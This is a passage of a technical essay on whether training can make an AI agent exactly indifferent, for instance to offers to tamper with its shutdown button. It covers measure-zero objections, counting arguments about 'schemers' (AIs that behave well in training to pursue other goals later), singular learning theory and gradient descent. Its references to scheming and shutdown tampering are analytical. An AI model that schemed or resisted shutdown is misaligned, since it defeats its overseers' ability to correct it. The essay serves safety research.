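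Networks can still predict well under this restriction. Toure and Stephens trained several common types from scratch this way, and these networks were competitive with groups of five ordinary networks while using up to 33 times fewer parameters.

Whether this makes the agent safe depends on the formula for the gap, as a two-by-two matrix W shows. Suppose the gap is the determinant w₁₁w₂₂ − w₁₂w₂₁. If all four entries are independent normal weights, the gap is 0 with probability zero. If the engineer writes W as the product of a column A and a row B, the determinant is 0 for every setting of the factors, so the agent is safe before training starts. But if the gap is w₁₁ − w₂₂, the same restriction doesn't help, because the safe factors form a null set among all factors and the critics' argument applies again with A and B in place of W.

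So a set being null in the full weight space does not by itself imply that training will miss it. The engineer can choose a parametrization that makes training certain to land in a particular null set. An exact design needs a parametrization that builds in indifference and still lets the agent learn its job, and the theorem leaves open how to find one.

### Counting functions and counting weights

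The measure-zero objection resembles *counting arguments* about AI goals and shares their weak point. One such argument is about *schemers*, AIs that behave well during training only so that they can pursue some other goal later. It holds that a well-behaved AI needs a fairly specific goal, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still score well in training, so there are more possible schemers and training will probably produce one. The argument relies on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give equal probability to every possibility unless we have a reason to favour some of them.

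Opponents of this argument answer that the same reasoning implies that neural networks never learn anything general, because many functions fit any set of training examples and almost all of them give wrong answers elsewhere. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) studies functions that take seven on-off inputs and return yes or no. The inputs have 128 possible combinations. If the training data cover 64 of them, 2⁶⁴ functions (about 18 billion billion) fit the data perfectly, but only about 1 in 220 billion of these functions is right on at least 58 of the other 64 combinations. A learner that picks uniformly from the functions that fit does no better than chance on those other combinations, as Mingard and colleagues confirmed, while networks trained on simple targets do far better.

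So indifference over functions fails badly as a forecast of training. Defenders of counting mostly accept this, but they think the count should cover weight settings or algorithms instead of functions. A simple function can have a huge number of implementations, since much of a program or network can vary without affecting what it does. Counting functions treats a function with a million implementations the same as a function with one.

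In the toy agent from earlier, suppose a and b are whole numbers from 1 to 6, like two dice. Their product can take 18 different values, so counting functions gives the safe value, 6, a share of 1 in 18. But four of the 36 weight settings produce 6, namely (1, 6), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (6, 1), so counting weight settings gives it a share of 1 in 9. The product 25 also gets 1 in 18 when we count functions, but only 1 in 36 when we count weight settings.

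This reply is sound, but it leaves the original argument about schemers with less support than it seemed to have. The argument's defenders concede that nobody understands the weight space of large networks well enough to do the count. They use simpler stand-ins, such as a prior that favours short programs or small circuits, so their conclusion depends on how well the stand-in matches real networks. Some opponents add that if we use the distribution from which engineers actually draw the starting weights, we no longer need the principle of indifference, because we are describing a known random process. Whether or not we call that a counting argument, it requires evidence about the process.

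Counting goals directly is harder to justify. It would make sense if a network stored its goal in a separate component and training set that component more or less at random. If a goal is only a convenient summary of how a network behaves, we can learn little about which behaviours training produces by listing possible goals.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) estimates how many weight settings of small networks reach each combination of training and test accuracy. Each weight could be only −1 or +1, so a network with 75,958 weights had 2^75,958 settings. The estimates came from a random walk that steers away from results it has already met often. The task was to recognize handwritten digits, where random guessing is right 10% of the time. Among settings that fit 30 training images perfectly, the most common test accuracy was 28.5%. With 300 images it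 was 66.6%, and with 600 it was 75%.

Counting weights therefore predicts real learning, whereas counting functions predicts none. Gradient descent did better still, so the weight count doesn't fully describe training. One run of the count took 645 hours for a network of about 152,000 weights, so this method is far from feasible for a language model with billions of weights.

### What random networks compute

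In symbols, the induced distribution gives each function f the probability

P(f) = ∫ 1[the network with weights w computes f] p(w) dw

Here p is the density of the starting weights, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Mingard and colleagues estimated P(f) for the seven-input functions by drawing 100 million random weight settings. They wrote each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones and measured its complexity K by how well a compression method could shorten it. The probabilities fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose, in line with an upper bound of 2^(−aK + b), where a and b are constants.

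But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. In networks with small random weights, this growth nearly cancelled the bias toward simple functions, so a random network was about equally likely to have any level of complexity. When Mingard and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the weights from 1 to 8 in tanh networks, the bias weakened. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions together now had most of the probability, and the trained networks generalized much worse on simple targets. In ReLU networks, the scale of the weights hardly mattered.

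These results support the complaint that measuring volume over weights is different from counting functions. They also show that the induced distribution can depend on how the starting weights are drawn, not only on the architecture. The null sets stay the same, because normal distributions with standard deviations of 1 and 8 give probability zero to the same sets of weights.

Individual functions have positive probability in this experiment because a threshold converts the network's continuous output into yes or no. Suppose the 128 inputs were offers to tamper with a shutdown button and the outputs were "accept" and "refuse". An agent that always refuses would compute a constant function, as would one that always accepts. Constant functions are the simplest, so the induced distribution would give both a relatively high probability. If safety instead required the output before the threshold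 to be exactly 0 for some input, the same random tanh network would have probability zero of being safe, unless its structure forced that output to be 0.

A design may therefore have probability zero when we define it by values but positive probability when we define it by choices. A defender who defines the design by choices has to show that those choices are enough for safety, including choices outside any finite list of offers.

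There is less evidence about the induced distribution in the kind of network behind language models. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that transformers with random weights already have extreme preferences for some next words, or pieces of words, over others. Which ones they prefer depends on the random seed, which fixes the starting weights. Enough traces of these preferences survive extensive training to identify the seed a model started from. A uniform distribution over behaviours is therefore a poor description of an untrained transformer. But a preference that changes from seed to seed gives no general reason to expect the specific tie that safety requires.

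*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) credits early work on very wide networks with the idea that random networks define a prior over functions, and notes that later work proved a simplicity bias for wide ReLU networks with binary inputs. This prior describes networks before training, so using it to predict what trained networks will do also requires knowing how much of it training preserves.

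Even a well-measured prior can favour the wrong functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that explanations of learning by a simplicity bias presuppose that simpler models really are better. It also separates the *support* of a prior, roughly the functions it allows, from the way it divides probability among them. This distinction is useful for exact designs, because a gap of 0 lies in the support of a bell curve, where every interval around 0 has positive probability, even though 0 itself has none. Discussing the work of Mingard and colleagues, *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues more generally that a Bayesian prior is strictly unjustified, so the practical task is to understand its assumptions.

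Pakman and colleagues argue that it is "either tautological or ill-defined" to say that networks generalize because good solutions fill a large volume, since which solutions are good depends on data outside the training set. They prefer to start from the simplicity bias of the induced distribution, which we can define without knowing the right answers. Explaining safety by saying that safe networks fill a large volume has the same defect. The claim might be true, but we would still need to know which feature of the parametrization makes it true.

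### Bertrand's chords

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a puzzle in 1889 that people in this debate still use. If you draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and then draw a random chord of the circle, how likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

If we pick two random points on the circle and join them, the answer is 1/3. If a corner of the triangle is at one of the points, the chord is longer than a side only when the other point falls on the opposite third of the circle. If we instead pick a random radius and a random point along it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle, the answer is 1/2, because the point has to be in the inner half of the radius. If we pick a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint, the answer is 1/4, because the midpoint has to fall in a circle with half the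 radius and a quarter of the area.

Each of the three methods treats a different quantity as uniform, and the phrase "random chord" doesn't specify which one to use. A June 2026 forum discussion applied this point to AI goals, arguing that we can't say how likely a friendly goal is until we know how training selects goals, and that a uniform distribution over our own description of goals may have little to do with that selection.

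The puzzle does less damage to claims about null sets. Consider chords that pass exactly through the centre of the circle.

| Method | Longer than the triangle's side | Within 1% of a radius from the centre | Exactly through the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random endpoints | 33% | 0.64% | 0 |
| Random point on a radius | 50% | 1% | 0 |
| Random midpoint | 25% | 0.01% | 0 |

The three methods differ by a factor of 2 on Bertrand's question and by a factor of 100 on near misses, but they all give an exact hit probability zero. Each method has a positive density almost everywhere over a chord's distance from the centre and its direction, so all three have the same null sets. A critic can therefore accept Bertrand's point and still claim that an exact value has probability zero, but not that training will miss by a wide margin.

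Some participants in the discussion replied that the choice of measure hardly matters for friendly goals either. They argued that friendly goals will be rare under almost any distribution over minds unless someone builds very specific information into it. This argument has some merit. If a goal takes many independent details to specify, a distribution that ignores those details will seldom produce it, so even odds would be a strange starting assumption.

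But "almost any distribution" itself requires a measure over distributions. The reply also leaves out selection. Perhaps only a tiny share of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has produced legs repeatedly. Training also adds a great deal of specific information through its data and objective. Rarity before selection is a reason to ask what selection favours, but until we know, it is weak evidence about the result.

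### Tiny probabilities that training overcomes

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) studied Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They considered the region around its weights in which a network behaves almost identically, with a KL divergence below 0.01. They estimated that a random draw from the model's starting distribution would have about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing in that region.

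One reason for using the starting distribution is that Lebesgue volume can be infinite. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, some pixels were blank in every image tested. The weights attached to those pixels could take any value without affecting the results, so the region of equivalent networks had infinite volume. Under a bell-curve starting distribution, every region has a probability of at most 1.

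The estimate for Pythia may be much too low. The method measures how far the region extends in random directions, and these tend to miss the few directions in which it extends furthest. Scherlis and Belrose corrected for part of this, but they don't know how accurate their figures are. Still, no plausible correction would make the region easy to hit by guessing. A learner that drew random weights until it hit the region would need about 10^360,000,000 tries on average, while gradient descent reached it in one training run. Other runs would probably end in other regions, so the figure isn't the probability of getting a good language model. But the example does show that training can reach a region whose probability under the starting distribution is tiny.

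A more informative comparison is between networks that do equally well in training. Scherlis and Belrose made this comparison with image classifiers of 3.4 million weights. They trained one normally and "poisoned" another by training it to do well on the ordinary examples but also rewarding it for wrong answers on a separate set of images. The poisoned network generalized worse, and its region of near-identical behaviour was smaller. A similar test for exact designs would compare agents with a gap near 0 to equally capable agents with a larger gap, and would need a cutoff for "near 0".

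## The case that learning concentrates on non-generic weights

Two weight settings can do equally well in training but differ in how far the weights can move before the network gets worse. *Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe began to develop in the late 1990s, describes how this difference affects a Bayesian learner. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates near the most degenerate of the best-fitting weights, which typically form a null set. Supporters of the theory therefore reject the idea that learning has to avoid non-generic weights. The theorems support them in a limited sense, because with any finite amount of data the posterior is concentrated close to the null set, but the set itself has posterior probability zero.

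### The learning coefficient

Let K(w) be the amount by which a network's expected loss on new data exceeds the lowest value that any weight setting can reach. For a small tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the settings with K(w) < ε. If K is real-analytic, then as ε shrinks

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln(1/ε))^(m−1),

where c is a constant, as Watanabe explains in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022). The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*, and the whole number m is the *multiplicity*.

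If the best setting lies at the bottom of an ordinary bowl, K = w₁² + … + w_d², the settings within the tolerance fill a ball of radius √ε. Their volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Flatter valleys have smaller coefficients. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) compares the bowl w₁² + w₂², which has λ = 1, with w₁²w₂⁴, which has λ = 1/4. Dividing the tolerance by 100 divides the first volume by 100 but the second by only about 3. The paper also describes λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error.

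The multiplicity m sets a logarithmic correction, which varies more slowly than the power of ε. Suppose K = a²b², with a and b each between −1 and 1. Then K is below ε when |ab| is below t = √ε. By the formula for products of two random weights, this holds on a fraction t + t ln(1/t) of the square. Since t is ε to the power 1/2, λ = 1/2, and the logarithm means that m = 2.

Different solutions of one problem can have different coefficients, so Lau and colleagues define a local version, using only the volume in a small ball around one setting. Take an agent with a single weight w and a preference gap of f(w) = (w + 1)(w − 1)². Its loss is the squared gap, K = f². The gap changes sign at w = −1 and touches zero without changing sign at w = 1. (*DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, part of an online introduction to the theory, uses a similar example.)

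Near w = −1, K is about 16(w + 1)², so it stays below ε on an interval of length √ε/2, and λ = 1/2. Near w = 1, K is about 4(w − 1)⁴, so the interval has length √2 · ε^(1/4), and λ = 1/4. For ε = 0.0001, the two lengths are 0.005 and 0.14. Both solutions are single points with zero length, but w = 1 has far more near-solutions around it.

In real networks, much of this flatness comes from parts that the network doesn't need. Watanabe, in *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*, proves an upper bound for a network with M inputs, N outputs and one layer of H hidden units, when H₀ of those units are enough to compute the true function:

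λ ≤ ½ [H₀(M + N + 1) + (H − H₀) min(M + 1, N)]

With 10 inputs, one output and 100 hidden units, the network has 1,200 weights, and λ would be 600 if the loss had an ordinary quadratic minimum. If five hidden units are enough to represent the target function, λ is at most 77.5. At the best-fitting weights, the other 95 units are switched off or redundant, and the set of such weights has Lebesgue measure zero.

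### From volume to posterior odds

Give the one-weight agent a flat prior between w = −2 and w = 2, and let its posterior after n examples be proportional to exp(−nK). This uses the expected loss in place of the average over n random examples. Each region's share of the posterior is proportional to

Z = ∫ exp(−nK(w)) dw = ∫ n exp(−nε) V(ε) dε ≈ c Γ(λ + 1) n^(−λ).

The second integral groups the weight settings by their loss, and substituting V(ε) = cε^λ gives the last expression. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Near w = −1, c is 1/2 and Z is about 0.44 n^(−1/2). Near w = 1, c is √2 and Z is about 1.28 n^(−1/4). The odds for the region around w = 1 are therefore about 2.9 × n^(1/4). That region has about 90% of the posterior probability at n = 100 and 97% at n = 10,000.

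Real data make the loss fluctuate. Watanabe's main theorem shows that these fluctuations don't change the rate. The *free energy* F_n is −ln Z_n, where Z_n is the average of exp(−nL_n(w)) over the prior and L_n is the average loss on the n examples. The theorem states that

F_n = n L_n(w₀) + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + O_p(1),

where w₀ is a best-fitting setting and the last term is a random quantity that stays bounded as n grows. Besides an analytic loss, the theorem needs a condition on how much the loss varies from example to example near the best settings. A low free energy means a large share of the posterior. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalizes complexity, with λ in the place where classical statistics has d/2.

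Now apply the formula separately to two regions that fit equally well, with coefficients λ₁ > λ₂ and multiplicity 1. The accuracy terms cancel, and the odds in favour of the second region are

exp(F₁ − F₂) ≈ C n^(λ₁ − λ₂),

where C is a random factor that neither grows nor shrinks systematically with n. In the one-weight agent the exponent is only 1/4. Large networks leave room for much bigger differences. If λ differs by 10 and C is near 1, the odds at n = 10,000 are 10⁴⁰ to 1.

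The cancellation requires the two regions to make the same predictions on the kind of data the learner sees. If they make different predictions that are equally good on average, chance differences in their total loss typically grow like √n, which soon outweighs any multiple of ln n. So the theory applies most clearly to comparisons between different ways of implementing the same behaviour.

The concentration also helps Bayesian learners predict. Levine notes that when the model can represent the truth exactly, the expected error on new data is about λ/n, so the regions the posterior favours also predict best. This result applies only to new data of the same kind, and it doesn't show whether the favoured region is the safe one.

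Nobody can compute λ by hand for a large network, but sampling can estimate it. In the one-weight agent, the average of nK over the posterior near a solution is λ. Lau and colleagues use a refined version of this idea, sampling weights around a trained network and measuring how much the loss rises. They checked the method on linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where the true λ is known.

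### Close to the null set at every finite n

However large n is, the posterior density at w = 1 is finite, so the probability that w is exactly 1 is zero.

| Examples, n | Share near w = 1 | Typical gap there | Probability that w = 1 exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0.05 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 97% | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 0.0005 | 0 |

The typical gap (its root mean square) is √(λ/n), so it shrinks tenfold each time the data grow a hundredfold. The posterior probability of any interval around 1, however narrow, approaches 100% as n grows. The posteriors therefore converge to a distribution with all its probability on the single point w = 1, called an atom, even though no posterior at finite n has an atom.

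The same holds for any network, because a set with prior probability zero keeps probability zero after any finite amount of data. Critics of exact designs are right about that, but it doesn't follow that the learned gap will be far from zero. The probability that the agent's gap is within 0.001 of zero rises from 1.1% under the flat prior to about 34% after 10,000 examples.

The theorem describes the limit of infinite data, which no learner reaches. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, remarks that even a huge dataset is far from infinite for a deep network. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) calls the theory inherently asymptotic and develops a version for finite samples. The one-weight agent is simple enough for the formulas to be accurate at n = 100, but this doesn't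 show how much data they would need to be accurate for a language model.

A Bayesian learner can give an exact value positive probability if its prior already does. Statisticians do this by treating the exact value as a separate model. Watanabe and Amari's *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine when the True Parameters* discusses choosing between a network and a model that always outputs 0 by comparing their free energies. If the truth differs from 0 by a KL divergence of c/n, this method selects the model that always outputs 0 for large n, whatever the value of c. An engineer who wants exact indifference could similarly train one agent with the tie built in and one without, then compare them. This choice isn't available with a single network that has a continuous prior over its weights.

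### Slow concentration and sudden jumps

Concentration can also be very slow. With K = a²b² on the square, the best settings are the points on the two axes, and the most degenerate of them is the origin. But all of these points have λ = 1/2. The origin differs only in having multiplicity 2 instead of 1, so the odds in its favour grow like ln n rather than a power of n.

Take the box around the origin in which |a| and |b| are both below 0.1. Rescaling the integral shows that, for large n, the posterior share outside the box is approximately

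9.21 / (ln n + 1.96).

This is about 82% at n = 10,000 and 45% at n = 100 million, and it falls to 10% only at about 10³⁹ examples. In the limit, a and b both end up near 0, but that is a poor prediction for any realistic amount of data. The gap ab is still close to 0 almost everywhere in the posterior, so a design that needs only a small gap would be unaffected, but one that needs both weights to be small would usually fail.

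The posterior can also favour one solution until n is large and then shift to another. Suppose an error in the training data moves the one-weight agent's target from 0 to −0.01, so the loss becomes (f + 0.01)². A setting just below w = −1 now fits perfectly. Near w = 1, the gap never goes below 0, so the loss is at least 0.0001. The odds nevertheless favour the region near w = 1 by about 8 to 1 at n = 100 and 7 to 1 at n = 10,000. They become even at about n = 30,000, and by n = 100,000 they are more than 1,000 to 1 against it.

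In general, the posterior concentrates in the region with the smallest value of nL + λ ln n, where L is the region's lowest expected loss. It can favor a less accurate but more degenerate region at first because that region's penalty, λ ln n, is smaller. It eventually shifts to a more accurate region because n grows faster than ln n. *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* describes this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Watanabe calls the shift a phase transition and warns that such jumps make it hard to tell whether learning has gone wrong.

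These jumps help the case for non-generic weights because they show that hidden units can be redundant even when no small network can compute the true function exactly. In the earlier paper, Watanabe shows that a Bayesian network with limited data does best when it behaves like a smaller network, and that it uses more of its hidden units as n grows. At each stage, the posterior lies near weights that leave some units idle. But if a safe solution is favored for its degeneracy and fits the data slightly worse than another solution, the posterior will eventually move away from it as n grows.

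### The Jeffreys prior removes the advantage

So far the prior has been flat over the weights. The Jeffreys prior instead has a density proportional to the square root of the determinant of the *Fisher information matrix*. This matrix measures how strongly a small change in the weights changes the network's predictions. The prior's density is therefore zero wherever the weights can be changed in some direction without a first-order effect on the predictions.

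For the one-weight agent, the Jeffreys prior is proportional to |f′(w)|, the steepness of the gap. It is zero at w = 1, where the gap only touches zero. Each region's share is now proportional to

∫ exp(−n f(w)²) |f′(w)| dw,

and we can change the variable of integration from w to the gap y = f(w). Near w = −1, the gap passes once through all small values, negative and positive, and the integral is √(π/n). Near w = 1, the gap comes down to 0 and goes back up, so it takes each small positive value twice and no negative value. The integral there is 2 × ½√(π/n), which is the same. The two regions get equal shares, and more data don't change this.

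Watanabe's general method for finding λ shows how the prior affects it. A theorem by Heisuke Hironaka guarantees a change of variables that turns K into a product of even powers. If a variable u appears in K as u^(2k) and in the prior's density (including the stretching factor from the change of variables) as |u|^h, it contributes (h + 1)/(2k), and λ is the smallest contribution. Near w = 1, 2k is 4, so the flat prior, with h = 0, gives 1/4, and the Jeffreys prior, with h = 1, gives 1/2.

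Theorem 2 of Watanabe's *Algebraic Information Geometry* gives the general result. Assume that the model has d weights and that some setting w₀ of them, in the interior of the prior's support, reproduces the true distribution exactly.

- If the prior is positive throughout that interior, then 0 < λ ≤ d/2 and 1 ≤ m ≤ d.
- If the prior is the Jeffreys prior, then either λ > d/2, or λ = d/2 and m = 1.

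Under the Jeffreys prior, degeneracy cannot bring λ below d/2. For networks with one hidden layer, Watanabe proves that λ is exactly d/2, even when the true function needs only some of the hidden units. The penalty is then the same for all solutions, so the argument that learning concentrates on degenerate weights no longer works.

Supporters of the theory reasonably reply that the Jeffreys prior makes networks learn badly. In the example with 1,200 weights, the expected error on new data would be about 600/n, compared with at most 77.5/n under a positive prior. Watanabe's 2024 review rejects the Jeffreys prior for this reason. The Jeffreys prior also may not exist for many networks. In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) show that in ReLU networks the Fisher matrix is degenerate at every nontrivial weight setting. The Jeffreys density would then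 be zero almost everywhere, so it couldn't be rescaled to have a total probability of 1. Engineers also draw starting weights from bell curves, which are positive everywhere.

These are reasons to prefer a positive prior over weights when predicting what networks learn, but the concentration still depends on the measure. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) makes this explicit by defining the local coefficient λ through an integral over Lebesgue measure on the weights. Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse, because the stretching factor then lies between two positive constants. Such changes also preserve the property of being null. Neither λ nor that property need be preserved under a change to a parametrization whose map to the old one can't be smoothly inverted.

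In an example from Watanabe and Amari, a linear model with weights w₁, …, w_N has λ = N/2. Writing each weight as a product, w_j = a·b_j, leaves the set of possible functions unchanged. But if the true function is zero, λ falls to 1/2, so the new parameterization makes the zero function much easier to learn.

The favoured function needn't be simple. Lau and colleagues construct a one-weight model, w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The coefficient λ is 1/2 when f₁ is the truth and 1/16 when f₂ is, so the lookup table is easier to represent in this model. They accept a critic's point that a bias towards small λ can't by itself explain why networks prefer simple functions, since λ measures complexity relative to the chosen model. They suspect that real networks are less arbitrary, because a network's weights work more like the source code of a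 program than like a dial between two ready-made functions. This is plausible but unproven.

### Sard's theorem and smooth zero-loss sets

Critics can also apply the measure-zero objection to the theory itself. The one-weight agent has a degenerate solution only because its target, 0, is exactly the value at which the gap touches without crossing. If degenerate solutions appear only for special targets, they may be too rare to matter.

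Musat (2025) proves a theorem of this kind in *The Geometry of Grokking*. It concerns a network with d weights, trained with squared error on k examples with m outputs each. A *singular point* is a weight setting at which some combination of the km training outputs doesn't respond, to first order, to any small change in the weights. Musat shows that if the network is smooth and has at least as many weights as training outputs (d ≥ km), then for almost every dataset the zero-loss set contains no singular points.

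The proof fixes the training inputs and varies the targets. By Sard's theorem, a standard result about smooth maps, the outputs that a network produces at its singular points have measure zero among all possible outputs, so targets drawn from a continuous distribution match one with probability zero. The one-weight agent's gap has zero slope only at w = 1 and w = −1/3, where it equals 0 and 32/27, so every other target gives a zero-loss set without singular points. The two-weight toy agent outputs ab, and its only singular point, a = b = 0, is in the zero-loss set only if the target is 0. Its actual target is 6, so its zero-loss set is a smooth curve.

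The curve ab = 6 has no singular points, but it has zero area, and the agent can move along it without changing its loss. Murfet and colleagues show that if K looks like a sum of d′ squares around each best setting, then λ = d′/2, even when d′ is smaller than the number of weights. For this curve, λ is 1/2 instead of 1. In Musat's setting, the zero-loss set has d − km dimensions and λ = km/2, so a network with 1,000 weights and 100 single-output examples would have a 900-dimensional zero-loss set and a λ of 50 instead of 500. Even without singular points, then, the posterior concentrates near a null set with many flat directions.

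Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks*, distinguish two kinds of degeneracy that are easy to confuse in this exchange. In the networks they study, each hidden unit raises its input to a fixed power. Scaling a unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weight down can leave the function unchanged, so every weight setting has flat directions. For high enough powers, a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output has six weights but only four effective ones. Some settings have additional flat directions, and Kohn and colleagues prove that, for high enough powers, these are exactly the settings in which a hidden unit is inactive or redundant. The required powers are far from those used in practice. With two layers of weights and a maximum width of three, the power has to exceed 54.

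Sard's theorem doesn't rule out the first kind of degeneracy, but that kind doesn't favor one solution over another. Under Musat's conditions, every zero-loss setting has the same coefficient, km/2. If we fix a dataset that meets these conditions and sharpen the posterior around it, the odds between two zero-loss regions approach a constant instead of growing without limit. With this reply, we can still claim that learning approaches null sets, but not that it increasingly favors the most degenerate part of them.

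Supporters can answer that Musat's conditions don't fit the limit they study. Watanabe's theorem keeps the network fixed and lets the data grow, so the outputs to fit eventually outnumber the weights. The theory compares weights by their expected loss over the whole data distribution. If a smaller network can compute the true function, some best-fitting weights in the larger network have idle units, and λ can differ between best-fitting weights. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (Kurumadani, 2024) gives a formula for λ at many of the non-singular ones. The λ of the whole model is the smallest of these local values, taken over all best-fitting weights, so each value from the formula is an upper bound on it.

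"Almost every dataset" also depends on a measure, in this case Lebesgue measure over the targets. But engineers don't choose targets at random. Classification labels are often exactly 0 or 1, and anyone who trains for indifference sets the target for the gap to exactly 0, which is the target that produces a singular point in the one-weight agent. A critic who invokes Sard's theorem therefore needs a reason, such as label noise, to treat real targets as draws from a continuous distribution.

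Even if noise moves the target, a nearby singular point still affects the posterior. Suppose the one-weight agent's target moves from 0 to 0.01. The solution at w = 1 splits into two, at about 0.93 and 1.07, each with λ = 1/2, like the solution near −1. The odds in favour of the pair are about 10 to 1 at n = 100 and 32 to 1 at n = 10,000. They then stop growing and settle at about 28 to 1. The posterior behaves much as it would with a target of 0 until there are enough data to distinguish 0.01 from 0, which takes roughly 1/0.01² = 10,000 examples.

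Watanabe and Amari studied this situation because, they argue, the truth in practice is often near a singular point but not on one. They used the model a(b₁e₁ + … + b_N e_N), where the e_j are fixed functions of the input, and set the truth at a KL divergence of c/n from zero, so that it approached zero as n grew. They then compared the model's expected error with that of the ordinary linear model with N weights. With N = 2 or 3, the singular model does worse at some distances from the singularity. In their calculations for N from 4 to 6, it does better at every distance, although the advantage shrinks as the truth gets farther from the singularity.

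## Whether gradient descent ends up where the posterior does

Engineers don't train large networks by sampling from the posterior, so the theorems about degenerate weights matter for exact designs only if gradient descent behaves enough like a Bayesian learner. The two differed in Pakman and colleagues' count, where gradient descent generalized better than the typical weight setting that fits the same images. Later evidence is mixed. Gradient noise can draw weights towards a null set, sometimes more strongly than the posterior would, but it may be a different null set, and the solution a run finds often depends on where it starts.

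### One weight and two solutions

The one-weight agent, with gap f(w) = (w + 1)(w − 1)² and loss f², shows several ways in which gradient descent and the posterior can differ. With 10,000 examples, the posterior puts 97% of its probability near w = 1 and the rest near the less degenerate solution, w = −1. Gradient descent with small steps only moves downhill, and the loss has a peak at w = −1/3, so runs that start to the left of the peak end at −1 and runs that start to the right end at 1. If the starting weight is uniform between −2 and 2, 42% of runs end at −1 and 58% at 1, however much data there is.

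Training time matters too. With a step size of 0.001, each step near w = −1 removes about 3% of the gap, so 1,000 steps shrink it by a factor of more than 10¹⁴. Near w = 1 the loss is so flat that the gap falls only like 1/(16t), where t is the step size times the number of steps, and after 10,000 steps it is still about 0.006. The flatness that concentrates the posterior near w = 1 therefore slows gradient descent there. Large steps, however, favor w = 1. If the step size is above 1/16, runs can't settle at w = −1, because each step from nearby lands further away, while w = 1 remains stable.

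Random noise could carry a training run over the peak. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds fresh random noise to every step of gradient descent. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) uses the known result that, with suitably scaled noise, the long-run distribution of such a process is the posterior. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is also noisy, but its noise varies with the weights and can vanish.

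Even SGLD may need far too long. For the one-weight agent with 100 examples, the time to cross from −1 to 1 is roughly proportional to e^(1.4 × 100), or about 10⁶¹. This figure isn't typical, since a network with many weights may offer a way around the peak, but it shows that SGLD can have the correct long-run distribution and still not reach it in any actual run. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) makes the same point in terms of limits. Taking the noise to zero before the training time goes to infinity gives the result of plain gradient descent, here 42% and 58%, while taking the limits in the opposite order gives the posterior, with all the probability at w = 1.

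### A posterior limited by access

The most direct attempt to connect the two is *Almost Bayesian*, in which Hennick and De Baerdemacker model late training as diffusion through a porous medium, like water seeping through soil. In ordinary Brownian motion, the distance from the start grows like √t. In their model it grows more slowly, like t^(d_s/2λ). Here λ is the local learning coefficient, and d_s, the *spectral dimension*, measures how quickly the process reaches new weight settings. From this they derive an effective diffusion coefficient D for a chosen length scale ξ:

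D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s)

In a region where D is constant, the long-run density of the weights is then proportional to exp(−L(w)/D), where L is the average training loss and a friction constant is set to 1. With a flat prior and n examples, the posterior is proportional to exp(−nL(w)). Raising the first expression to the power nD gives the second, so SGD samples from a *tempered* posterior, as if it had 1/D examples instead of n. In Hennick and De Baerdemacker's interpretation, the two differ because SGD can't easily reach some of the places where the posterior has probability.

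The derivation assumes large batches, a small learning rate, noise of roughly equal strength in all directions, and a λ that is constant across the region. It also assumes that SGD settles into a steady state, which the paper's abstract qualifies with "if it exists". A run that keeps drifting, however slowly, has no steady state. The theory doesn't fully cover Adam either, and in the experiments λ predicted how far the weights moved much less accurately under Adam than under SGD.

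If these assumptions hold, SGD's steady state, like the posterior, gives every null set probability zero and favours the flatter parts of a region. But the formula applies only inside a region where D is constant, and it can't by itself determine how many runs end up on each side of a barrier.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested the diffusion model on small language models trained on simple stories. The distance moved closely followed a power law, with an exponent of 0.33 for a model with 1 million weights and 0.49 for one with 33 million. Brownian motion would give 0.5. They also confirmed a prediction that d_s is at most λ, but they calculated d_s by multiplying the fitted exponent by 2λ, so the inequality holds whenever the exponent is at most 0.5, whether or not λ affects the diffusion. A more informative result is that λ was strongly correlated with the total distance moved in networks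 trained on handwritten digits with large batches and low learning rates.

To compare SGD with the posterior itself, they trained 500 copies of a small network, from different random starts, to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They grouped the solutions into clusters and used SGLD to estimate each cluster's posterior probability. SGD reached one cluster more often than its posterior probability predicted. After they corrected for tempering, the two distributions over clusters almost matched, with a KL divergence of 0.009.

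This result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The researchers chose ξ to make the theory fit the SGD results. They also started SGLD from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest λ, and used a step size of 0.00001. The estimated posterior would therefore probably miss any region that SGD never found, so the test couldn't detect the most important kind of disagreement.

### Noise that draws neurons together

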